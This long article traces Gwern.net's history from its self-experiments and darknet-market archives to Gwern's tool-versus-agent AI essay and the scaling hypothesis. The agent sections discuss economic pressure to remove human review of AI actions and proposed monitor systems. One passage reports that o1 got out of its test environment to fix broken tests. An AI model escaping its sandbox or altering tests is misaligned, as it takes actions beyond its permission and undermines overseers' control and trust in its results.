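# Gwern.net and the scaling hypothesis, 2010 to 2026

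## The website and its early experiments, 2010 to 2015

Gwern.net is the website of Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who publishes long essays, statistical analyses, datasets, reviews, poems and short stories. It went online in October 2010. On the front page, Branwen lists AI scaling, the study of how AI systems improve as they grow, first among the subjects the site is known for, ahead of darknet drug markets, self-experiments and memory research. The AI writing came late. For the first five years, Branwen mostly used the site to try to settle practical questions with statistics.

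According to *About This Website*, Gwern created the site's repository of text files on 26 September 2008, partly from existing writing, and added about 130 documents over the first three years. The site first ran on Gitit, a wiki program that required a separate revision for every page edit. Gwern found this stifling and was using only the finished pages anyway.

The replacement was Hakyll, a Haskell program that builds a static site by converting every source file into a web page ahead of time, so the server only has to send the files. The sources are in Markdown, plain text with a few marks for headings, links and emphasis, which the converter Pandoc turns into HTML. The Hakyll file that gwern (2010) wrote for the site is dated 1 October 2010 and is marked as edited on 6 April 2026, so the same much-altered program has built the site for nearly all the time it has been public. Among the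 site changes in *May 2026 News* (2026), Gwern lists a proposal to replace both Hakyll and Pandoc with a purpose-built compiler that has its own dialect, "Gwerndown".

Gwern rented space from the host NearlyFreeSpeech.net until June 2012, then from Amazon, and moved to a dedicated server in 2020, after a monthly bill in 2019 reached $124. Much of the site's current design also came later than the early essays. According to *Design Of This Website*, Said Achmiz, who has worked on the design since 2017, developed much of the JavaScript and styling. Pointing at a link opens a preview of its target, and long digressions stay folded until a reader opens them.

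### Long Content

Gwern thought most blog posts gave a poor return on effort, since a few people read them on one day and nobody reads them again. Gwern's alternative was Long Content, meaning pages that the writer keeps revising and that should stay useful for decades. The method is to keep a stock of permanent drafts and add a citation or a paragraph when something turns up. The writer never has to formally start a piece, which is the painful part, and never quite finishes it. Gwern's notes on the anime series *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, for example, drew on discussions going back to 2004, and Gwern hoped to finish them in 2020.

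Gwern wanted some pages not only to survive but to gain value with age, and used predictions to achieve this. An essay that makes a forecast becomes more interesting once the date has passed, whether or not the forecast was right. Gwern had collected or made 219 predictions about the later Evangelion films alone. Preserving the files matters for the same reason. *Gwtar* describes a format devised in 2026 for packing an archived web page into one file. In it, Gwern hopes that other people will rehost the material once Gwern.net "inevitably dies".

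Because the drafts are at every stage of completion, each page carries labels. One gives its status, from loose notes through draft and "in progress" to "finished". Another gives Gwern's confidence that the main ideas are right, on an eight-term scale that includes "certain", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "impossible". Gwern took the idea from the blogger Muflax, who labelled posts with an "epistemic state". A third label ranks importance from 0 to 10. Genetic selection of embryos and the evolutionary pressures towards autonomous AI rank at 10, while a small self-experiment with a supplement gets 0 or 1. According to the site's *Changelog*, Gwern added the importance ranking only in March 2017, when he also renamed the older "belief" label "confidence".

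The date on a page marks its last meaningful change, so it does not reliably show when Gwern wrote a particular sentence. Adding ".md" to a page's address brings up the current source text, but outsiders depend largely on the changelog, the monthly newsletters and web archives to trace the page's history. The changelog needs to be read with some care because Gwern has added later corrections to old entries.

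Readers supplied many of the corrections. In November 2011 Gwern put an anonymous feedback form at the foot of every page, and two years later counted 116 messages from 1.35 million visitors. The largest group was corrections and reports of problems, with 34 messages, followed by praise, with 31. The site had 2.88 million page views over those two years, more than a third of the 7.98 million it drew from 2010 to 2020. By 8 November 2022 the source text had grown to 4.38 million words in more than 443 files, and the compiled site, including hosted documents and archives, took up over 72 gigabytes.

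### Self-experiments

Between 2012 and 2015 Gwern ran a long series of trials on sleep, mood and productivity. The *'QS' directory*, named for the "quantified self" movement of people who track their own data, includes trials or analyses of potassium, caffeine, treadmill desks, the phases of the moon and the weather. Many were blinded self-experiments, in which Gwern did not know on a given day whether the capsule held the substance or a placebo. Gwern could not test low-level laser therapy this way, and it provided the clearest lesson of the series.

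The therapy involves shining weak near-infrared light at the head. The proposed mechanism is that particular wavelengths act on a protein in the mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, and so speed up the cell's metabolism. Gwern had analysed another person's data on the lamp and reaction times in December 2013, and meanwhile used an LED device at home and kept records. By August 2014, these covered about a year and showed much higher productivity on days with the lamp. Gwern announced positive findings on the Quantified Self forum in *LLLT: initial results*, and *August 2014 News* (2014) described the lamp as correlating with "large increases". The newsletter also reported the start of a randomized follow-up.

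Gwern changed the design only slightly, flipping a coin each time to decide whether to use the lamp. Blinding the trial would have required a way to cut the power at random without Gwern noticing. On Reddit, Gwern balked at paying about $50 for a programmable switch, and another user suggested hiding extension cords in a cardboard box. The trial ran unblinded and finished in March 2015, showing no effect. Gwern concluded in *March 2015 News* (2015) that the earlier correlations had been "grossly overestimated".

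Why would the same lamp, on the same person, give such different answers? Gwern's explanation, in *Self-experiment risk-taking interview* (2026), by van Nostrand and Branwen, is reverse confounding: a productive day led to using the lamp, and the lamp did nothing for the day. Take the average score on lamp days and subtract the average on the others. The difference has two parts:

difference = effect of the lamp + (how good lamp days would have been anyway − how good the other days would have been anyway)

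In the first year, nothing kept the bracketed term at zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all days are good and score 4, the other half are poor and score 2, and the lamp has no effect. If Gwern uses it on three good days in four and one poor day in four, lamp days average 3.5 and the rest 2.5. The lamp then appears to add a full point, and another ten years of such records would make the error look more certain. A coin flip doesn't depend on whether the day is good or poor, so if it decides when the lamp is used, the bracketed term shrinks towards zero over enough days and leaves the real effect.

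The lack of blinding matters less here than it would have for a positive result. Gwern knew which days were lamp days and had been sure that the lamp worked. That expectation would normally raise the ratings, but they stayed flat. The experiment could still have missed a very small benefit, but the ratings showed no sign of a large one.

The best-known trial of the series tested LSD microdosing, which means taking doses too small to cause a trip in the hope of improving mood or creativity. The evidence at the time consisted of some old experiments and many anecdotes. Gwern ran a randomized, blinded trial from September 2012 to March 2013. *LSD microdosing RCT* reports that no benefit reached statistical significance and that several measures showed worrying negative trends. The trial shows only that microdosing did not visibly help one person over half a year. Gwern posted the write-up to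 the forum Hacker News in October 2013 (Gwern 2013, *LSD microdosing*), where it drew 114 comments, including one from an admirer who found the article too dense to finish. Gwern acknowledged a lot of criticism but still thought the trial had set a standard for later work, and added in 2026 that subsequent blinded research had largely found the same.

Gwern ran two randomized experiments on what time of day to take vitamin D and reported that an evening dose substantially damaged sleep. Gwern once recalled this as the largest effect in the whole series of experiments, at roughly 0.7 of a standard deviation. The result was an error, which a bracketed note in the *Changelog* attributes to a flaw in the analysis. A better analysis found no particular harm or benefit. Yet in the 2026 conversation between van Nostrand and Branwen, Gwern describes the damage to sleep as a real finding and uses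 it as a model of a clean hypothesis, apparently having forgotten the correction.

Some experiments did find effects. In one reported in October 2014, software that reddens the screen at night moved Gwern's bedtime about 20 minutes earlier, and Gwern has used it ever since. But a trial on one person cannot show whether others would respond the same way, and collecting enough data even for that person can take months. A treatment that acts and wears off within a day can be tested in a month or two. One that takes three days to start working needs separate blocks of days with gaps between them, and Gwern estimates that such a trial takes about six months. Detecting an interaction between two treatments takes about 16 times as much data as detecting a main effect, according to a rule of thumb that Gwern cites from the statistician Andrew Gelman.

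Gwern largely stopped running these trials for another reason, a loss of faith in the measurements. The trials scored things like bedtime and self-rated productivity. Gwern noticed that on the best days, one project took over, with no gym visit and a later bedtime. An intervention that produced more such days would have lowered most of the recorded numbers. This casts doubt on the null results as well as the positive ones, because even a carefully randomized trial can miss an important benefit if it measures the wrong outcome. Gwern has sketched a statistical model in which a hidden level of energy can rise while some of the measured scores drop, but by early 2026 it had not gone beyond a toy simulation.

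### Memory and intelligence

Gwern used meta-analysis, a calculation that combines many studies into one estimate, for questions that one person's data could not settle. In 2008 the magazine *Wired* reported that dual n-back, a computer exercise in which one tracks two streams of items and spots repeats from n steps earlier, substantially raised IQ. Few things raise IQ, and the exercise takes half an hour a day, so Gwern wanted to know whether it was worth doing. Gwern also wrote a page of frequently asked questions, out of irritation with people repeating themselves on the exercise's mailing list, and by 2013 this page had led to a meta-analysis.

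The combined studies showed a gain on IQ tests, mainly in studies with a passive control group, whose members did nothing between the two tests. Most of the advantage disappeared in studies where the controls practised some other task. Gwern concluded that the exercise was probably not raising intelligence, and that people who had trained for weeks scored higher because they tried harder on the second test or expected to do better. A check added in May 2013 found no sign that paying participants reduced their gains. In November 2013 Gwern corrected several mistakes in the analysis after Redick, a researcher on working memory training, reviewed it.

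Spaced repetition has a firmer basis. It means reviewing a flashcard at growing intervals, ideally just before one would forget it, and Gwern practised it daily with the free program Mnemosyne. The program had collected review logs from its users since about 2004. In August 2013 Gwern analysed 48 million of those reviews by time of day and tentatively found that people remembered best around noon. As with the lamp, nobody had assigned the hours at random, so the result may reflect differences between people who study at noon and people who study at midnight. Gwern avoided this problem in a treadmill self-experiment by randomizing, and found that walking while reviewing cards made recall worse. In February 2014 Gwern released the full Mnemosyne dataset, 18 gigabytes holding 121.2 million reviews, far more than any laboratory study of memory could gather.

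### Darknet markets

Gwern's page on Silk Road drew the most readers. Silk Road was an online market, mostly for illegal drugs, that hid its location with the anonymity network Tor and took payment in Bitcoin. Gwern had complained that press coverage of it was sensational and shallow, and someone commissioned a better account from him. The page expanded to cover the market's history, related arrests and some statistics on its trade.

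It also brought Gwern into contact with academic work on the subject. Nicolas Christin of Carnegie Mellon University had copied Silk Road's pages over many months and estimated from buyers' feedback that scams were extremely rare. Christin wrote to point out that Gwern was quoting outdated figures from the first version of the resulting paper. Gwern thanked him, said that the scam estimate was hard to believe, and suggested specific ways the feedback could be biased. Christin rechecked the database and found at least one very large omission of scams, and probably a general undercount.

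When the FBI closed Silk Road in October 2013, its customers moved to rival markets. Gwern used survival analysis to estimate how long those markets would last. Medical researchers use this branch of statistics to study how long patients live, and Gwern had already applied it that year to Google's discontinued products and to Bitcoin exchanges. Many markets are still open when the analysis is done. Leaving them out biases the estimate towards short lives, and so does treating them as if they had closed that day. The standard method counts each market only for as long as it has been observed. If one of ten markets closes in the first month, nine-tenths survive. If two of the remaining nine are so new that their records stop there, seven are left under observation in the second month. If one of those closes, the estimated chance of lasting two months is 9/10 × 6/7, or about 77 per cent.

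In October 2013 Gwern offered bets based on these conclusions, that two of the successors, BlackMarket Reloaded and Sheep Marketplace, would close or fall to the police within a year, but found no takers. In a public offer in November, Gwern predicted that both would close soon, and they did, sooner than Gwern had expected. Two closures in the upheaval after a police raid are weak evidence for a statistical model, but Gwern had publicly committed to a forecast with a deadline while others could still bet against it.

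When a market closes, its pages usually disappear. Gwern began hosting copies of some market data in August 2013, spent part of October saving the Silk Road forums and vendors' public profiles, and in January 2014 started systematically copying every working English-language market. The resulting archives run to 2015. Gwern made them public and keeps a list of the outside research that uses them. Their main weakness, which Christin's database shared, is that a crawler records only what a site displays on the days it gets through, so the archives lack anything the operators had deleted by then.

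### The turn to AI

From early on, Gwern saw a real chance that AI would cause a technological upheaval during the twenty-first century and make most of the site's writing irrelevant. Gwern described Long Content as insurance against a future that turned out "surprisingly unsurprising". Records for July 2015 show that Gwern also had a practical interest in AI. Gwern had spent years testing fonts, indentation and the like with A/B tests, which show different visitors different versions of a page. Most of the differences were too small to measure. Gwern now proposed using reinforcement learning to train a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from step to step, to choose the site's styling.

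A neural network is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic units, which gets its behaviour from training on examples instead of from rules that a programmer writes. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that set the strength of the connections between those units. Reinforcement learning is training in which a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn reward. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a model. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of its training, in which it learns to make these predictions from a large amount of writing.

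Gwern first became interested in AI between 2004 and 2010 and doubted then that scale would produce it, but had reversed that view by 2020.

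## "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016) and its critics

Gwern's 2016 essay argues against a proposal to make AI safe by building only tool AI, meaning systems that answer questions or make predictions and leave every action to people. Agent AI chooses and carries out actions itself in pursuit of a goal. Gwern thought developers would build agents anyway, because agents would earn more money and be more intelligent.

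The proposal came from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. People kept asking GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute, a charity that wanted to work out how to give a very powerful AI goals compatible with human ones. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) thought any such AI would be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent even if 100 brilliant and experienced people had checked the safety argument, since one unnoticed error could cause disaster.

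Karnofsky preferred an AI with no goal of its own, like Google Maps. The program scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no goal that misleading anyone would serve.

In Karnofsky's scheme, tools and agents both start by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given existing data D. An agent then executes A, while a tool displays A, its likely consequences and other actions that scored well. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can have the software display A instead of executing it. He believed that they could do this with nearly all existing software and expected the same of a future general AI.

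Karnofsky had already heard early versions of both of Gwern's arguments. Some people said that a tool would have to act to collect data. Karnofsky replied that it could report which data it needed and why, and that people could relax their review gradually, one domain at a time. Others said that teams would build agents to outrace their rivals. Karnofsky answered that anyone reckless enough to do so would ignore safety theory too, so the remedy was security against such people. He thus treated the builders of agents as shortsighted exceptions, whereas Gwern's economic argument was about ordinary businesses.

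### The cost of human review

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that a person who must approve each action becomes a bottleneck. The page now cites research from as late as 2022, so many of its examples are newer than the argument. The slogan in its title goes back at least to the summer of 2016, when Gwern's *August 2016 News* attached a version of it to an article about killer robots.

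The argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up one part of a process. Let h be the share of the time that human review takes, and let s be the number of times faster the machine's part becomes. Then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

However large s becomes, the result stays below 1/h. Gwern's example is a high-frequency trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. Improving the program can at most double the firm's speed. If the overseer accounted for 10 per cent of the delay, the limit would be a tenfold increase.

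The same arithmetic shows why the temptation to remove the human reviewer grows as machines get faster. If a job takes 100 minutes, 90 for the machine and 10 for the person checking it, dropping the check raises output by only 11 per cent. If the machine becomes 100 times faster, the job takes 10.9 minutes, and dropping the check makes it about 12 times faster. A firm might then accept somewhat worse decisions from the AI in exchange for the speed.

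Reviewers can also add mistakes. In "advanced chess", where people play with a chess program's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players picked among moves the program suggested. By about 2007, Gwern writes, victories increasingly came from human errors that the opposing program could exploit, including slips of the mouse. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

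Gwern expected military drones to follow the same path, and a later addition to the page notes that by 2019 Pentagon white papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards. Another addition describes how YouTube replaced a system for predicting the next video with a reinforcement learning algorithm that accounted for the effects of its recommendations. The work's lead author called it the site's largest improvement from a single launch in two years.

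Chess and trading suit the argument unusually well, because decisions come fast and a bad one loses only a game or some money. Removing the human reviewer saves much less time when the slow step is a clinical trial, and Amdahl's law doesn't account for the harm from a rare disaster. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of such disasters may delay agents, but expects the commercial pressure to persist.

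Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, made a different objection in the 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler expected advanced AI to take the form of many services, each built for a limited task, and expected the development of new services to be automated too. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* summarises this view as holding that advanced AI need not be agentic or seek power by default, though there may be pressures in that direction. The economic argument gives firms a reason to replace human decision-makers, but it does not show that the replacement must be a general-purpose agent. A trading program, for example, can buy and sell without approval while being unable to do anything else.

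Gwern quotes a counterargument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argues that a modern economy contains too many tasks for anyone to write special software for each, and that some would change before the work was finished. Software that could learn new tasks by itself would be far more useful, he argues, and it would need general intelligence. The later success of general-purpose language models supports his argument. Drexler's point about limits still holds, since a company can give a very general model a narrow job and few permissions. Drexler also did not dismiss the dangers of agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* reproduces a passage in which Drexler calls the importance of these dangers "assumed, not debated".

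### Actions that improve prediction

Gwern's second, less familiar argument is that a system that can act will also learn and predict better, so agents will outperform tools even at the work the tools were built for. Gwern counts any choice that affects the result as an action, and arranges these choices in levels, from those made inside a single computation to those made in the outside world.

A neural network can control which parts of its input it focuses on and how long it computes. Attention mechanisms let it focus on the relevant words of a sentence or on a small, ambiguous part of an image. Other designs let it use more steps on hard inputs and stop early on easy ones. Their designers add a small penalty for each step, because a network trained only to minimise error would use as many steps as it could.

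An algorithm can choose its own training examples. A network that sees 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat can score well by calling everything a dog, and would learn more from 50 of each. In active learning, the program goes further and selects the examples it would learn most from. Gwern cites a toy problem in which this reduces the number of examples needed to bring the error down to ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). For example, a line from 0 to 1 might have a hidden point where the correct answer switches from "no" to "yes". To locate the point to within a thousandth, a program that receives answers at random positions needs roughly a thousand of them, while one that picks its positions needs about ten, because it can halve the remaining interval each time.

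The next level is the design of the network. Engineers had always chosen the number and arrangement of layers by hand, and in 2016 several groups used reinforcement learning to make these choices. In *2016 News*, Gwern called the papers "particularly surprising" and counted them among the most exciting work of the year. But in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a May 2022 post, Gwern conceded that automated architecture search had been "just a waste of compute" compared with making a standard model larger. This removes much of the support for this level of the argument, because the search was supposed to show that an agent-like process would beat a passive one, but it did worse than plain prediction with a bigger network.

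At the outermost level, a system runs experiments in an environment and learns from the results. Gwern's main example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. It first learned to predict the next move in a collection of human games, which made it a tool in Gwern's sense and brought it to professional level. It then played against itself and became superhuman. Self-play changed the objective from matching a human move to winning, and exposed the program to positions that were not in the human games.

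Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a program that has only studied their games has no examples of what to do after a terrible move. Gwern notes that such programs can respond badly to simple tactics that no competent player would try. A robot arm trained on random movements has a similar problem, because hardly any of those movements end with the arm gripping an object, and adding more will not help much. An agent can instead repeat its best attempt with small changes and learn from each result.

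AlphaGo is strong evidence for this level, though Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games at no risk. Attention is weaker evidence, because most attention mechanisms in today's language models learn through the same gradual error correction as the rest of the network, without rewards or trial and error. Their success shows that it helps to weigh some inputs more heavily than others, but it doesn't show that a predictor needs agency.

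Karnofsky, meanwhile, had moved towards Gwern's position. He announced a new view of AI risk on 6 September 2016 in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016). In the longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he admitted that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He also now doubted that people could see how a deep learning system reached its conclusions, which the original proposal had assumed. He still thought tools had some potential.

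### What the "trivial proof" leaves out

Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can choose to take no action except communicating, in which case it behaves exactly like a tool. Every tool is therefore a special case of an agent, so the best possible agent must score at least as high as the best possible tool. When other actions help, an agent can do better.

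The proof holds for the best possible system in each set, but developers get whichever system their training happens to find with the data and computing power they can afford. Gwern acknowledges part of this, adding that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough future for exploration to be worthwhile. The proof also allows a tie, and it ranks systems by performance alone, so an agent that scores slightly higher but occasionally causes a catastrophe still ranks first.

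Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, focused his criticism on computing power. His Windows on Theory post *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023) compares a language model to a forklift truck, which lets a weak person lift more than a champion weightlifter but has no goals of its own. Similarly, GPT models use the vast majority of their training compute to learn to continue a sequence, and the result is a general problem-solver that a person or an AI agent can use. Responding directly to Gwern's essay, Barak agreed that agents would exist and be useful, but argued that a model can make far more training updates on stored data than by acting and waiting for a reward.

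Gwern's page now describes reinforcement learning as "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", which is close to Barak's view. But Barak drew a different conclusion about risk. He argued that if most of an agent's intelligence comes from a model that many other agents can also use, one agent is less likely to dominate and a world of many competing agents is more likely. He did not claim that such a world would be safer.

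Another difficulty with moving from better prediction to danger is that tuning a learning rate or asking for another cat photograph is an action only in a very thin sense, and gives a program no power over people. A developer could let the program make every choice inside the computer and still have a person approve everything it does outside. Gwern's argument therefore depends on the two levels being hard to separate. Gwern argues that they are, using Karnofsky's own example of Google Maps. Drivers follow its directions, which changes the traffic and therefore the data that the program receives. Google presumably also tests variations on its users to increase usage. Together, the company, the software and the drivers form a system that acts on the world and adjusts to the results, which Gwern calls a "secret agent".

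That describes Google's business better than it describes the route calculation, but it shows that a display screen may give little protection. Stuart Armstrong, an AI risk researcher, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Tools want to become agents*. If a person asks a tool for the best plan that uses the available resources, those resources include the AI itself, which is probably the most powerful of them. The best plan may therefore be to let the AI do the work. The person can refuse, but would then be knowingly choosing a worse plan.

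### Agents inside a text predictor

GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in 2020, gave Gwern a new argument. "It From Byte", an appendix added to *The Scaling Hypothesis* in or after 2022, argues that a pure predictor can become an agent without any training in how to act. Internet text is full of people making plans and pursuing aims, so a model has to learn how such people behave to predict the text well. A suitable prompt can then make the model continue as one of them, and Gwern writes that "a sufficiently accurate simulation of an agent just is an agent."

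The appendix also cites SayCan, a Google project in which a language model helped to control a robot. When told to fetch a can of Coke, the robot planned the steps and often succeeded. Earlier, soon after GPT-3's public interface opened in July 2020, users were showing how it could drive a web browser. Karnofsky was right that a programmer could separate the calculation from the action, but many users did not want to keep them separate.

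Gwern doubts that removing all the human text would solve the problem, because thinking in terms of goals is a useful shortcut even for things that have none. To predict a river's course, one can simulate the water bit by bit, or treat the river as if it were trying to get downhill and read its path off a map. Physicists similarly find the path of a light ray by looking for the one that takes the least time. A network that had to model many such systems might learn a general method of identifying the quantity a system minimises and then working out which path minimises it. The network could also use this method for planning.

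Gwern doesn't expect this to happen with a single system. A network that only models the orbit of Pluto can learn that orbit directly, so the general method would be wasted effort. The number of systems needed is an empirical question, and the appendix has no experiment that settles it. The claim about human text is therefore much better supported than the claim about rivers and planets.

Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models, objected to describing them as agents. Gwern had said that people who use GPT for long enough start to see it as an agent that cares only about playing roles. Janus compared this to calling physics an agent that cares only about running the universe according to its laws, and argued that adding an agent explains nothing and may lead to bad predictions. Gwern accepted the comparison but replied that the description is simpler and more useful, even if it feels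 unnatural, as the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun once did.

Gwern and Janus disagree about whether the predictor has an aim of its own. For Karnofsky's proposal, it matters more whether the predictor can produce a character that plans and acts. Janus's picture doesn't rule that out, since a universe can contain agents without being an agent itself. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who signs as CRS (2025), disagrees with Gwern more than Janus does. He regards large language models as "a new form of information retrieval", closer to printing than to a mind.

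### Agents on sale, and the Scientist AI

In late 2024, developers began to combine the two methods that Barak and Gwern had stressed. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. To make them, developers took a model trained to predict text and used reinforcement learning to reward correct solutions, largely to mathematics and programming problems that a computer can check. DeepSeek found that the working grew longer during this training, so the model was learning to compute for longer, which is one of the choices on Gwern's innermost level. But the method depends on knowledge from pretraining, as Barak would have predicted.

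In 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser on a customer's behalf, and both OpenAI and Anthropic released coding agents that edit files, run tests and try again when the tests fail. By 2026 agents were ordinary products for consumers and businesses. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same explanation as Gwern, that building agents makes business sense because users want them. It also describes how o1 got out of its test environment to fix some broken tests.

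Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, illustrates the pressure to reduce human review. When it came out, it asked the user's permission before running most commands, but it also had a setting that skipped the requests. An agent that can write a program in minutes loses much of its advantage if it has to wait for a person's approval.

The main current alternative is "Scientist AI", which Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed in February 2025. One part of the system would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Neither would pursue goals in the world. An ordinary language model learns to continue what people write, but this system would treat their writing as evidence to be explained, in a direct attempt to avoid the imitation that worries Gwern in "It From Byte".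 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea.

Bengio allows that others may keep building agents, and one proposed use of the Scientist AI is to guard against harm from them. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action will do harm and block the action if the risk is too high. A guard that works at machine speed would avoid most of the delay that, by Amdahl's law, a human reviewer imposes on a faster system, which gives it a commercial advantage over Karnofsky's proposal. But it would have to predict the actions of agents that learn by trying things out, without trying things out itself, and Gwern's second argument implies that it would probably fall behind.

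## The scaling hypothesis and its forecasts, 2020 to 2026

OpenAI released its paper on GPT-3 on 28 May 2020. The model had nearly the same design as GPT-2, released a year earlier, but about 117 times as many parameters, at 175 billion. Gwern took the results as strong evidence for the scaling hypothesis, the claim that simple neural networks become generally intelligent when developers make them large enough and train them on enough varied data. The essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* began as a section of *May 2020 News* (2020). Gwern kept adding to it, so some passages describe the situation in October or December of that year.

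### GPT-3 and meta-learning

Brown, Mann and colleagues (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020) trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, mostly from web pages. They then tested it on tasks it had not been specially trained for. In the "few-shot" tests, the prompt usually held between 10 and 100 solved examples followed by an unsolved one, and the model's parameters stayed fixed. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, GPT-3 scored 64.3 per cent with no examples, 68.0 with one and 71.2 with many. The last score was higher than those of models that were trained specifically for such quizzes and, like GPT-3, could not look anything up. On another set, Natural Questions, GPT-3 scored 29.9 per cent, against 36.6 for a specialised model.

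Many researchers were unimpressed by GPT-3's mixed scores. Gwern thought the important result was that examples in the prompt helped larger models more. This was meta-learning, or learning how to learn, and nobody had designed GPT-3 to do it. If it had appeared just because the network was bigger, other abilities that seemed to need new designs might appear the same way.

Gwern expected a model of about 100 billion parameters, and suspected from other groups' models that the gains from size were already shrinking. But Brown and colleagues found that the loss kept falling along the earlier trend through another hundredfold increase in compute, with only slight deviations. By Gwern's estimate, GPT-3 cost roughly $5 million to train, so governments and large companies could afford to train much larger models.

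The essay separates two versions of the hypothesis. In the strong version, which Gwern attributed to OpenAI, researchers need only one architecture that works at any size. As they train larger networks, sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. In the weak version, which Gwern thought DeepMind held, researchers must still invent the right algorithm for each faculty, such as long-term memory or exploration, before scaling it up. A believer in the strong version would spend the next $100 million on a bigger training run, while a believer in the weak version would keep much of it for research. Gwern was guessing at both companies' beliefs from outside, and was unsure whether Shane Legg, a DeepMind founder, shared his colleagues' view.

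### Why predicting text might require intelligence

The case for the strong version rests on what a model must learn in order to predict text well. Gwern follows an imaginary model through training and gives its loss in bits per character. If the model assigns probability p to the character that comes next, its loss on that character is log₂(1/p) bits. A character stored as one byte has 256 possible values, so random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits.

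The model first learns how often each letter and space occurs, which brings its loss down to about 5 bits. Learning spelling and punctuation brings it to 3 or 4, though the output is still gibberish. The model then learns which words tend to appear together, for example that "Washington" is likely to turn up near "Jefferson", and the loss drops below 3. At around 2 bits its sentences begin to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 they can pass as human for a few lines. Gwern writes that people score about 0.7. The intermediate figures are only illustrations, based on Gwern's experience with small networks that predict one character at a time.

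Late in training, the remaining errors are rare and each adds almost nothing to the average loss. Gwern's example is a sentence about a girl named Janelle who ate ice cream "because she likes sweet things". A model that doesn't understand pronouns gives "he" and "she" equal odds, which adds one bit to its loss compared with a model that confidently predicts "she". The full sentence has 73 characters, so the mistake adds only about 0.014 bits per character, yet any reader would notice it. Keeping track of whether someone in a story died ten sentences ago reduces the average loss by far less. To remove the last few tenths of a bit, the model has to get a huge number of such cases right, and they involve causes, motives and logic. Gwern compares this to human decisions, since nearly everyone can pick up a mug and people differ mainly in a few unusual choices, one of which can put a person in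 jail.

Gwern had known this argument for years without finding it convincing, and compared it to a magic trick. It shows that a model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but not that any real model would get there. The necessary text might not exist. Networks might use all their capacity to memorise facts, or stop improving at a mediocre level because abstraction needed a different architecture. Theorists already had several algorithms that solve every problem in principle but need a computer larger than the universe. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind, so the argument depends on evidence that real models keep improving in the ways that matter.

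In the essay, Gwern also offers a tentative answer to the heavily debated question of why large networks generalise when they have enough capacity to memorise. He pictures a large network as a collection of many smaller models, whose errors tend to average out in favour of simple solutions. Models that memorise are quick to learn, so they dominate early in training. A table of sums, for instance, can at first take less space to store than a method for adding. But there are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another, and with enough varied examples the table becomes larger than the method, which then replaces it. Gwern cites experiments on video games in which agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels individually and did worse on others, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. These results support the claim that varied training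 data helps networks generalise, but they are weak evidence on whether a network works like a collection of smaller models.

### The loss calculation

To estimate how far scaling could go, Gwern took a formula from the GPT-3 paper:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. One of these is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. GPT-3 used 3,640 of them, and Gwern also considered a successor with 1,000 times as much:

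GPT-3: 2.57 × 3,640^(−0.048) = 1.73

1,000 times the compute: 2.57 × 3,640,000^(−0.048) = 1.24

The exponent is small, so each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only about 10 per cent.

Gwern put GPT-2's loss at 3.32 and GPT-3's at 1.73, and concluded that GPT-3 had cut the loss in half. This comparison mixes two units. The 3.32 is in bits, because Gwern read GPT-2's perplexity of about 10 from a graph and calculated log₂ 10. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options that would leave a model as uncertain as it is. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the study that established the trend, measured loss in nats, which use the natural logarithm. Its formula gives about 1.76 nats at GPT-3's compute, so Gwern's 1.73 is almost certainly in nats too. In nats, GPT-2's loss is ln 10, or 2.30, so GPT-3 cut the loss by about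 a quarter.

The correction helps Gwern's case. In the essay, Gwern asks what another cut of about 30 per cent might bring, given how much GPT-3 had gained from a cut of 50 per cent. If GPT-3's gains came from a cut of only 25 per cent, the next projected cut was slightly larger than the one that produced them.

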